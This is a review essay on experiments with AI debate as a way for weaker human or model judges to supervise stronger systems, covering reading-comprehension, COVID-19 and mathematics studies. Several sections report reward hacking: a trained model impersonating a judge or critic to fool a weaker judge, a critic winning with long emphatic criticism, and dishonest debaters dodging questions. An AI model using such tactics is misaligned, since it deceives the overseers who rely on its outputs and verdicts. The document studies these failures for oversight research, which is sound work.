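For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers to argue about QuALITY stories. For each question, the writers produced a short argument for the right answer and another for a wrong one, each with one to three excerpts from the story. The arguments didn't respond to each other, so the format was closer to double consultancy than to a real debate.

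The 194 judges came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They had 90 seconds per question and could see the whole story, either alone, with the excerpts, or with both the excerpts and the arguments. On about half the questions, those with the most tempting wrong answers, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts, and 71.7% with the arguments as well. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments, some after finding them misleading. They were about as accurate as the judges who had used the arguments.

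*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the lack of replies was the problem by adding counter-arguments, each attacking one of the existing arguments. The team kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them five minutes per judgment. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and excerpts, 72.8% when they also had the arguments, and 72.2% when they had the counter-arguments too. The remaining answers were mistakes or abstentions. The team then changed the bonuses so that answering paid off only when judges were at least 75% sure, and the arguments still made no significant difference.

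Poor writing probably doesn't explain why the study found no benefit. Team members rated a sample of the arguments from 1 to 10, and the average was above 7. At least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they were meant to attack. But the raters noticed that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, had two defensible answers, so even good arguments may not have helped. With only 16 judges, the study could also have missed a small benefit.

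### Taking the story away

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) also used QuALITY questions, but its judges couldn't read the story. They saw only the debaters' arguments and quotations, which software marked as genuine. Nineteen people took turns debating and judging, and 12 of them belonged to New York University's debate team. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered their score. The study compared debate with assigned consultancy, in which the consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater.

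Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference was just significant (p = 0.04), although both samples were well short of the 256 or so judgments per condition needed to detect a ten-point difference reliably. The test also treated every session as independent, though the same 19 people produced them all. The researchers devised the consultancy condition four months after they started collecting debates, so the mix of participants differed between the two conditions. They partly checked for these problems.

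Debate lost its advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as human debaters did, and it was unpersuasive when defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer as a consultant, compared with 60% when a human consultant did. When GPT-4 defended the right answer as a consultant, judges were right only 74% of the time.

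Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find an advantage for debate with AI debaters. They used the newer GPT-4 Turbo, had it write 16 versions of each argument, and kept the one that a model predicted the judge would find most persuasive. They chose 21 of 30 candidate judges without using the answer key, based on how often the candidates agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. The judges gave 953 verdicts, but on only 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with assigned consultancy and 60% with just the question and the two answers.

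Judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters after each round or only read the finished debate. Their confidence also helped predict whether they were right. In the read-only debates, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. When judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was most often because the debater defending the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

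### Judges with opinions

Judges are unlikely to have strong views about a science fiction story they haven't read. In 91% of the sessions run by Michael and colleagues, the judge began with between 45% and 55% confidence in each answer.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose claims about COVID-19 because they wanted judges with strong prior beliefs. They recruited 68 judges from 650 candidates, 34 with mainstream views of the pandemic and 34 sceptics. The judges ruled on claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. GPT-4o, which had reference sources to cite, argued both sides in debate and an assigned side in consultancy. The paper also covers climate change claims, but only model judges ruled on those.

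Each judge gave a verdict before and after the session. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. The final ten-point difference between debate and consultancy was significant. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both among judges with mainstream views and among sceptics. It finished 15 points ahead of consultancy in the mainstream group and 5 points ahead among sceptics because consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate and the sceptics more accurate. The difference in debate's advantage between the two groups was not significant (p = 0.13).

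The consultancy result depends heavily on how often the consultant is right. According to the paper's session counts, judges finished with the right answer 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it didn't. If the consultant had chosen its own side and judges had reacted the same way, the consultant would have needed to choose correctly only about 70% of the time to match debate. This is Roger's objection to assigned consultancy, applied to real data.

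Consultancy also left people with badly misplaced confidence. Their Brier score was 0.335, compared with 0.231 after debate and 0.25 for always answering 50%.

### The 2026 experiment

The experiment by Carro and colleagues, published in October 2026, had 507 participants, but only 172 were in the two groups most relevant here. In the debate group, 92 people each read one finished debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. In the consultancy group, 80 people each questioned one consultant. The other 335 took part in variations on debate.

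Before the debate, 38 of the 92 people were right (41.3%), and afterwards 53 were (57.6%). Nineteen switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. In the consultancy group, the number who were right fell from 41 of 80 (51.25%) to 39 (48.75%), with 16 people switching to the right answer and 18 away from it.

The researchers analysed each group with McNemar's test, which uses only the people who switched to determine whether one direction outnumbers the other by more than chance would explain. After they corrected for the number of tests in the study, the result was significant for debate (p = 0.028) but not for consultancy (p = 1.0). They concluded that debate improves accuracy and consultancy doesn't.

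The researchers measured how judges' beliefs changed because final accuracy mixes what judges learned from the debate with what they already knew. Asking the same people twice also let the researchers see which way each person's view moved. If nearly everyone had started out right, the experiment could have shown debate misleading people but hardly ever correcting them, so the researchers aimed for an even split between true and false general beliefs. They also wanted the same split in every condition to make the conditions easier to compare.

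The groups were only roughly balanced. People with the true general belief made up 47 of the 92 in the debate group and 48 of the 80 in the consultancy group. Among those with the false belief, 20% in the debate group were right about the specific claims at the start, compared with 37.5% in the consultancy group. Together, these differences put the debate group ten points behind at the start, so the two groups' changes are measured from different starting points. The debate group also began below the 50% that guessing would give, which is unsurprising because the researchers wrote the false claims to fit the false general beliefs.

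At the end, the debate group was 8.9 points more accurate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +24 points, so the difference could be due to sampling error. The debate group's change in accuracy was 18.8 points higher than the other group's, with an interval of about 2 to 36 before any correction for multiple tests. More than half of that gap is due to the debate group's lower starting accuracy. A significant change in one group but not the other is also weaker evidence than a direct comparison between them.

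Chance probably doesn't fully explain the improvement, although a group that does badly by chance will tend to do better the second time, with or without a debate. If people had just guessed again, those who started out wrong and those who started out right would have switched at about the same rate. In the debate group, 35% of the people who started out wrong switched, compared with 11% of those who started out right. In the consultancy group, the figures were 41% and 44%.

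Consultancy corrected wrong answers about as often as debate did. Debate's advantage came from people who started right, 89% of whom stayed right, compared with 56% after consultancy. Averaging the differences for people who started right and people who started wrong puts debate about 14 points ahead, with an interval from roughly 0 to 27. This calculation was done after the fact, but Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger set of sessions. Whatever their initial confidence, judges changed significantly fewer right answers to wrong ones with debate, while the share of wrong answers they corrected did not differ significantly. Compared with a single advocate who is wrong half the time, debate seems mainly to keep people from being talked out of right answers.

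The two conditions in the 2026 experiment differed in more than whether there was an opponent. People in the consultancy group could ask questions, while those in the debate group only read. The consultant and each debater had the same limit of 100 words per turn, so people in the debate group could read twice as much argument. Michael et al. and Khan et al. avoided this by doubling the consultant's word limit. Domain experts hadn't checked the claims that Carro et al. wrote.

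In one variation, 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as the main debate group. The researchers took this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related claims, but the interval runs from 49% to 67%, so there may have been no benefit. In another variation, people discussed the debate in small groups after reading it. Discussion made them more confident, but their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. A majority vote of three people who had read the same debate worked better, with accuracy rising from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it.

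### Comparing the studies

The table gives accuracy at the end of each session, and also before the session if the researchers measured it then. The figures for the single-turn study cover the half of its questions described above.

| Study | Questions | What judges lacked | Who argued | Comparison | Sample | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | QuALITY | Time (90 seconds with the story) | Human writers, no replies | Story and excerpts without arguments | 194 judges | Arguments 71.7%, no arguments 73.3% |
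| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | QuALITY | Time (5 minutes per judgment) | Human writers, one reply | Story and excerpts without arguments | 16 judges | Arguments 72.2%, no arguments 74.8% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | QuALITY | The story | Students and researchers | Assigned consultancy | 154 debates, 96 consultancies | Debate 84%, consultancy 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | QuALITY | The story | GPT-4 | Assigned consultancy | 87 debates, 76 consultancies | Debate 78%, consultancy 80% |
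| Khan and colleagues | QuALITY | The story | GPT-4 Turbo | Assigned consultancy, no help | 21 judges, 953 verdicts | Debate 88%, consultancy 78%, no help 60% |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims | Expertise and sources | GPT-4o | Assigned consultancy | 68 judges, 448 sessions of each kind | Debate 63.2% to 70.1%, consultancy 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claims about science and technology | Expertise | Claude Opus 4.5 | Assigned consultancy | 92 judges for debate, 80 for consultancy | Debate 41.3% to 57.6%, consultancy 51.25% to 48.75% |

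### Why the results differ

Debate showed no benefit until judges lost access to the story. A plausible explanation is that judges with the story and 90 seconds can search for the answer themselves, and reading arguments uses up some of that time, while judges without the story have only the debaters to rely on. None of the six studies tested this by showing the same debates to one group with the story and another without it. Parrish and colleagues varied the excerpts by themselves and found that they helped. Khan and colleagues varied the quotations only with model judges, which did worse without them.

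Debater skill is another possible explanation. In the study by Michael and colleagues, replacing GPT-4 with skilled students raised judges' accuracy from 78% to 84% in debates and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancies. Supporters of debate would hope for this pattern, since it suggests that better debaters help the judge and better consultants do more harm. However, neither difference was significant, and GPT-4 differed from the students in more than skill. Khan and colleagues varied the debaters' skill much more systematically and found a similar pattern, but again only with model judges. It's also unclear whether skill explains the null results of 2022, since the writers' arguments got good ratings.

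The two-turn study is the only one that varied the number of turns with human judges, and the second turn didn't help. Extra rounds didn't help Khan and colleagues' model judges either. Still, in a quarter of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could expose the other's lies. Replies may matter more when the judge can't look anything up in the story, but none of these studies tested that with human judges.

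Researchers can't easily assign beliefs at random, so Rahman et al. and Carro et al. compared people who already held different beliefs and may have differed in other ways too. The false beliefs also affected initial accuracy much more in one study than in the other. Before the COVID-19 debates, sceptics were right 62.0% of the time and people with mainstream views 64.2%, so scepticism about the pandemic hardly affected their answers to the specific claims. In the 2026 study's debate group, people with the false general belief were right 20% of the time before the debates, compared with 61.7% for the others. Those with the false belief gained 24 points and the others 8.5, but neither gain was significant after correction, and people who start at 20% have more room to improve.

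How much debate appears to help depends heavily on what it is compared with, even within one study. Khan and colleagues found that debate was 10 points better than consultancy and 28 points better than no help, with the same questions and judges. The 2022 studies used a harder comparison because their judges already had the story and the best excerpts. Debate could beat a consultant who is wrong half the time and still add nothing for a judge who has the relevant text. None of the six studies let the consultant choose its answer.

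### Finding evidence and judging it

Suppose a judge has to say why a captain in a story turned back, and one sentence in the story says that the ship was out of fuel. A debater quotes the sentence and the judge picks the right answer. Any reader shown that sentence would have done the same, and a good search tool might have found it. The debate makes the judge more accurate but no better at telling a sound argument from a misleading one.

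There are signs that this happened in the experiments with hidden stories. Debates helped by showing judges the right passage rather than more text. Michael and colleagues found that judges saw only 3.5% of the story in debates, compared with 5.8% in consultancies. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent would have had every reason to quote it. In the 2022 studies, where judges had the excerpts either way, the arguments added nothing. The model judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments, because the arguments helped the debater on the wrong side.

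Supporters of debate can reply that superhuman systems will also have evidence that their judges lack. Michael and colleagues point out that language models already draw on far more information than any one person supervising them. If competition between AIs reliably reveals such evidence, debate is useful even if the judge reasons no better than before. The judges also needed very little of the story, which is encouraging because the evidence on a real question may be far too long to read.

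This reply works best when the judge can check that the evidence is real. In the experiments with hidden stories, software verified the evidence. Khan and colleagues warned that without this check, a debater on the wrong side could invent a version of the story in which its answer was correct. They added that stronger models may know things they can't easily cite. The reply also doesn't help a supervisor who has all the evidence but can't follow it. The 2026 experiment comes a little closer to that case, because the debaters had no private text to quote. But its judges lacked facts as well as expertise, and they couldn't check the facts the debaters gave them.

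Researchers could separate the two effects by hiding the story from two groups of judges, then showing one group the whole debate and the other only its verified quotations. If both groups did equally well, the arguments would have added nothing beyond the quotations. The 2022 studies made almost this comparison, but their judges could also read the story.

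## Using a weaker model as judge and training the debaters

Researchers would need hundreds of human verdicts per group to find out whether judges learn from a debate's arguments or only from its quotations. Models can give that many verdicts quickly and cheaply, so many recent experiments use a weaker model as the judge. For their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues made about five million calls to language models, covering nine sets of questions, four judges and six methods.

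Human judges are even less practical for training. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, and every practice debate needs a verdict to decide the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about a Google DeepMind experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that a single attempt at a long task can be millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long. No person could read that fast enough to supply the reward.

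An oversight test already replaces the target question with a proxy task. A model judge replaces the person as well, so the result is evidence about human supervision only if both replacements behave enough like the originals. A model judge may know answers that people don't, or may be swayed by things that wouldn't sway a person. It may also make the same mistakes as the debaters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal acknowledged this risk in their experiments, where each judge came from the same model family as its debaters.

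Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use current models to reward the next generation in training, while people write the rules of the debate and audit the results. In that case, the model judge would not be standing in for a person. But the first replacement would remain, because developers would still need to know whether the judge was reliable on questions that nobody could mark.

### Debates between untrained debaters

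In the 2024 study, Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. On questions about a text the judges could not see, debate made them more accurate than direct answering or assigned consultancy did, except for the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. Giving the judge the text worked better than debate.

When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate still beat assigned consultancy. Compared with direct answering, debate made GPT-3.5 slightly more accurate, made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemma and Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate. Kenton and colleagues considered the GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 results the most informative, because Gemma may have been too weak to follow the debates and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. That is reasonable, but it gives less weight to both judges that did worse with debate.

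Running three rounds of debate instead of one didn't improve results, and neither did having the debaters pick the most persuasive of four possible arguments. The researchers suspected that the judges lacked practice, since developers mostly tune models to answer questions rather than to weigh two sides. They also stressed that they had only prompted the debaters, not trained them.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tries to explain when debate works. In its experiments, a critic reads a proposer's answer and may agree with it. Debate beat open consultancy in three of five pairings of a strong debater with a weaker judge, and made no difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who saw only the answer, and the judge usually checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic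 had no clear advantage and the judges checked less when a critic was involved. Among the correct verdicts reviewed, one of these judges had done its own checking in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates.

*When does debate help a weak judge* gives an example of each outcome. One programming problem asked for a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program ruled out totals below $n$, but the smallest possible total is $2n-1$. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave a case that broke the program, the judge worked through the case and changed its verdict. In another debate, the critic correctly said that a program failed when $n$ was 0. The judge made a table of checks in which it credited the program with a special case it didn't contain, then dismissed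 the objection.

Five pairings are too few to establish the explanation. A measure unrelated to debate would have a one in ten chance of ranking the three successful pairings above the other two, and the researchers looked at more than one measure. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, so general ability could explain the difference.

The researchers later added mathematics and reported gains over consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and subject. The table gives macro-F1 scores from *When does debate help a weak judge*, including scores for judges who saw the proposed answer with no further argument.

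| Subject | Debater and judge | Answer only | Open consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
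| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

In all three mathematics rows, the judge did worse with the consultant's arguments than with no arguments. The gpt-oss judge counts as one of the five successes because it scored six points higher with debate than with consultancy, but it did just as well with only the answer as with debate. Debate clearly beat the answer alone in four of the eight rows.

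It's also unclear how much the judge contributed. In the original three successful pairings, the judges' scores after a debate were within three points of the critic's score, so a developer could have used the critic's opinion instead. That would be safe only if the critic were honest. These critics could agree with the proposer and weren't trained to win, so Julian Michael commented that the method sounded like "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate.

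The researchers advise developers to test the critic and judge on a small labelled sample of the questions they care about before relying on debate, but this isn't possible for target questions, because nobody can label them.

### Whether models can stand in for people

Carro and colleagues tested debate with human judges and model judges on the same claims. Accuracy rose significantly after debate for people and for GPT-5.2, which went from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 did not change significantly, going from 85.3% to 78.9%, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell significantly, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A team using one of these models to represent people could have concluded that debate helps, has no effect or does serious harm, depending on which it chose.

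The models' prior knowledge probably explains much of the difference between them and people. When the researchers told the models to hold a false general belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% before debate to 20.2% after it, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. People who really held the false belief gained about 24 points.

The models' prompt makes it hard to compare how easily people and models change their minds. The researchers asked the models to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to the false belief may have been following the first instruction. They acknowledged this, and also that some model judges were nearly as capable as the debaters.

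Model judges are still useful for trying out many versions of a method cheaply. Before assuming the results hold for human judges, a team could have a small group of people judge a sample of the same debates, to see whether the methods rank in the same order as they did with the model judge.

### Training against a judge that never changes

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earned high rewards more likely. When another model assigns the rewards, this is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The risk is that the model learns to earn rewards without doing the task well, which is called reward hacking, or judge hacking when the rewards come from a judge.

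In early work on reading questions, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to debate by having it practise against itself, and found that this made the judge more accurate (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). The debaters had to defend assigned answers, so the experiment didn't show whether training would lead a model to give better answers of its own.

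*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) tested training the debaters with a weaker model as judge. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both debaters, Alice and Bob. Alice solved a competition-style mathematics problem and Bob criticised her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and judged whether Alice's final answer was correct.

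The judge ruled eight times on each debate, and each debater's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. If six of the eight favoured Alice, Alice received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The same model played both debaters and was trained on both roles, while the judge was never changed. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The debater model started slightly below that and soon surpassed it.

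In the single-player baseline, Alice had no critic, and the judge ruled on the solution alone. The researchers used true answers to score both versions, but not to reward them. A third version, rewarded according to the true answers, served as the ceiling.

Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while accuracy rose, peaked and then fell. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell steadily. With a critic, the correlation held up for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak. Peak accuracy was 72.63% for the baseline, 74.74% for debate and 77.30% for training on true answers, so the share of the gap recovered was

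$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 0.45$$

The 45% therefore corresponds to a gain of about two percentage points. It is also imprecise, because the ceiling comes from a single training run. If the ceiling were 75.85%, the bottom of its 95% interval, the share would be about 66% rather than 45%.

The shape of the accuracy curve matters more than the height of its peak. The researchers used the true answers to locate each run's peak. A developer working on target questions would see only the reward, which kept rising in the baseline as accuracy fell, and would probably train for too long and end up well below 72.63%. The choice of stopping point matters much less with debate. Burns and colleagues also had trouble knowing when to stop in weak-to-strong training.

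Debate may have looked more stable partly because it trained more slowly. To keep the two roles stable, the researchers used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. Slower learning could delay judge hacking without preventing it. A baseline trained at the lower rate would help separate the effect of debate from the effect of slower learning.

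An experiment with a weaker judge suggests that the debate itself helps. The researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. Accuracy fell most with no critic, less with one, and least when Alice could also reply to the critic. With the reply, Alice was almost as accurate as with the normal judge and no reply. The extra round had not helped with the normal judge.

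The statistics are also less certain than they look. The debate result pools four runs with different word limits or prompts, while the baseline pools three repeats of a single setup. The researchers estimated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledged that this was overconfident because their calculation treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

### What the models learned to do

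The baseline's transcripts show how the judge became less able to evaluate Alice's solutions. Alice began adding comments written as if by the judge or a critic, although the baseline had no critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. Alice also declared problems flawed and adopted an authoritative tone. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

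A trick that fools the judge can work on many problems, while solving them correctly requires working through the details of each one. That would explain why the gap between rewards on training problems and new ones was much smaller when the rewards came from a model judge than when they came from true answers. It also means that testing on new problems won't expose judge hacking if the same judge scores the test.

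With a critic present, Alice stopped impersonating anyone but still took shortcuts. Bob often pointed out steps that Alice really had skipped, but also quibbled over the wording of problems. In most runs, Bob was prompted to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but Bob earned more reward when Alice lost. Late in training, Bob rarely conceded, whichever prompt the researchers used. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, Alice did so at first but learned from the rewards to solve the problems instead, with or without a critic.

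Ignorance alone doesn't explain Bob's poor arguments. A critic that can recognise errors may still find it easier to win by bluster. In a separate experiment, the researchers used true answers to reward a critic for classifying Alice's solutions correctly, and it learned to do this reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggested that the judge's verdicts might be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge might not readily change its verdict.

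### Finding the word limit without an answer key

The results depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs without a limit, they grew much longer, and Bob won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias toward long arguments. Accuracy collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton. The team then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for going over, and all three gave similar results. At 150 words, Bob used more bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated, but Alice's accuracy stayed stable.

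Developers might have noticed the original problem without an answer key, because the critiques were getting longer and Bob was winning nearly every time. Anyone who read a few critiques would have seen capital letters and claims of catastrophic flaws. But on target questions, a critic could also win nearly every time because nearly every answer was wrong. Reading the transcripts would help only if a person could tell real flaws from invented ones.

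Choosing the limit is harder than noticing a problem. A developer without an answer key could see that a 100-word limit made the contest more even, but not whether it had made Alice more accurate. The limit might also have excluded good criticism, since a hundred words may be enough to identify a mistake in arithmetic but not to explain why a missing study undermines a hundred-page report.

One option is to set the limit on mathematics problems and keep it for other tasks, which assumes that real flaws take about as long to explain in both. Another is to plant errors in work on the real topic and choose a limit that lets the critic explain them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with smaller models and using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for the right answers. This would be useful for research, but there is no stronger judge for the most capable model,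 and the stronger judge could share some of the weaker one's errors. With any of these options, developers would be using another proxy to tune the method.

### How much the critic needs to learn

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, which Kenton and colleagues describe as concurrent with theirs. The proposer's accuracy rose, but judge hacking got worse as the critic learned to win with spurious criticism. Kenton and colleagues point out that the starting model could already solve most of the problems, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The problems Kenton and colleagues used left more room for improvement without that limit.

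The proposer's accuracy can rise even as the judge gets worse, because training depends on differences in reward. If an aggressive critic leaves the judge accepting only 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, right solutions still receive three times as much reward on average, so training still pushes the proposer toward right answers.

Whether this counts as success depends on which output of the debate developers want to use. Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer and accept that Bob may lie, as long as Alice improves. That isn't good enough for someone who wants to act on the judge's verdict about a particular answer. Excusing a bad critic this way is also risky on target questions, because nobody can measure whether Alice is improving on them.

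In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment studied the critic's role without training any models. For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. They could then imitate a better-trained proposer by favouring the solutions the judge rated highest, or a better-trained critic by favouring the critiques that lowered the judge's rating most. Each question took about 52,500 calls and cost about $500, so the main experiments used only 28 questions.

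On programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's rating alone made them less accurate, but adding an ordinary critic reversed this. Choosing the most effective of ten critiques made no detectable difference to accuracy on the programming questions, the logic puzzles or the formal proofs. Adding a rebuttal helped on the programming questions and logic puzzles but hurt on the proofs. Giving the proposer more room to think also worked better than debate on the proofs.

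This seems to conflict with the Google DeepMind experiment, where critics that didn't train alongside Alice gave results similar to or worse than the baseline. The difference may be how much pressure there was on the proposer to fool the judge. Choosing among a few dozen solutions is mild pressure, and Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic might help only once the proposer has learned to exploit the weaker one. The method also chooses separately for each question, so it can't reproduce a proposer learning a trick on one problem and using it on all the others, as Alice did with impersonation. The result therefore suggests that an untrained critic may be enough at first, but not that it would still be enough after long training.

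### Wider gaps between judge and debaters

Kenton and colleagues write that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model in training. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tests whether this gap matters or only the judge's quality. Wang trained small models on school mathematics with various judges and no critics. In one comparison, a 0.5-billion-parameter model was trained with a judge six times its size, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a judge about five times its size. After about 26 steps, the first judge accepted half of the wrong answers it would once have rejected. The second judge, which was larger and more accurate, took about 90 steps to reach that point. If the gap determined how quickly judges were hacked, the first judge should have lasted at least as long as the second.

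Across 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less often by the end. But Wang couldn't statistically separate this from the effect of the gap, and all but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they judged. The result is a reason to be cautious about using the gap alone to predict how well oversight will work.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, made such a prediction for debate and three other contests between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings gives the probability of winning. If the overseer's rating in a contest is $E_G$ and its opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

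$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

They then related each model's rating in the contest, $E_d$, to its general ability, $g$. They assumed that the contest rating stays flat below some minimum ability, rises in a straight line, and flattens again once more ability no longer helps:

$$E_d(g) = \begin{cases} E_{d_1} & g \le g_1 \\ E_{d_1} + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_{d_2} & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

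In debate, the judge was the overseer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people and models into common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, while the debaters' rating stayed roughly constant. Suppose a judge has an even chance of being right. If its replacement is 400 points lower in general ability, and this makes its debate rating 200 points lower, the formula gives the replacement a 24% chance of being right.

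Engels and colleagues also modelled a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. With a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated success rates of 51.7% for debate and 9.4% to 13.5% for the other contests. The rates fell further for stronger systems. Debate's lead is hard to interpret because a judge choosing between two answers would be right half the time by guessing, at least in a single step.

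Extending the curve to much stronger systems assumes that the straight line continues, or that any plateau is in the right place. Data from weaker models may not show where a plateau begins. Extending the curve also assumes that general ability is the right scale. Engels and colleagues took their measure of general ability from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the chatbot response they prefer, and acknowledged that it may partly reflect style rather than ability. Applying the curve to human judges would also require rating people on that scale.

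The curve also comes from models that researchers prompted, rather than trained, to debate. The flat line for debaters is encouraging because it suggests more capable debaters don't gain an advantage over the judge. But after training, Bob became far more effective against the same judge, until the researchers limited the length of the critiques. A curve for trained debaters could therefore look quite different, even if training didn't change their general ability.

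## Testing for failures that the usual questions do not show

In the Google DeepMind experiment, Bob's long critiques became a problem only after training had made Bob good at winning. Other failures depend on the question. A debater can hide a false step in an argument with a thousand steps but not in one with three, so a study that only uses questions with short answers won't show whether debaters would hide one. Researchers at OpenAI ran into this failure in 2019, while staging debates about puzzles from a physics book.

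### The physics debates at OpenAI

Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and their colleagues wanted to know whether people who didn't understand a subject could get correct answers from experts in it. Their first plan, described in *Writeup*, was much like the later studies. Debaters exchanged statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were to judge the transcripts. The team would then compare the workers' accuracy with that of people who had read either nothing or one explanation that might be wrong. The workers rushed, but the debates still didn't work reliably when the team switched to very able judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate.

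The team then stopped measuring debate against a baseline and instead aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. When a dishonest debater won, the researchers worked out how, changed the rules to prevent it and ran more debates. If a version of the rules held up, they planned to test it with harder questions and offer a bounty for breaking it.

One of the team's physics puzzles is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team had also tried debates about a text that the judge could see only in quotations, but preferred physics because it requires the judge to deal with unfamiliar concepts. They wanted questions that the debaters understood, and had trouble with one about slinkies because they could see the answer in videos but nobody on the team could explain it. They later screened judges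 with a short test. To pass, a judge had to get all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

At first, dishonest debaters won by ignoring questions, pretending not to understand them and steering the discussion elsewhere. The team responded by making each debater set out a few short claims, choosing one disputed claim for the next round, and deciding the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute.

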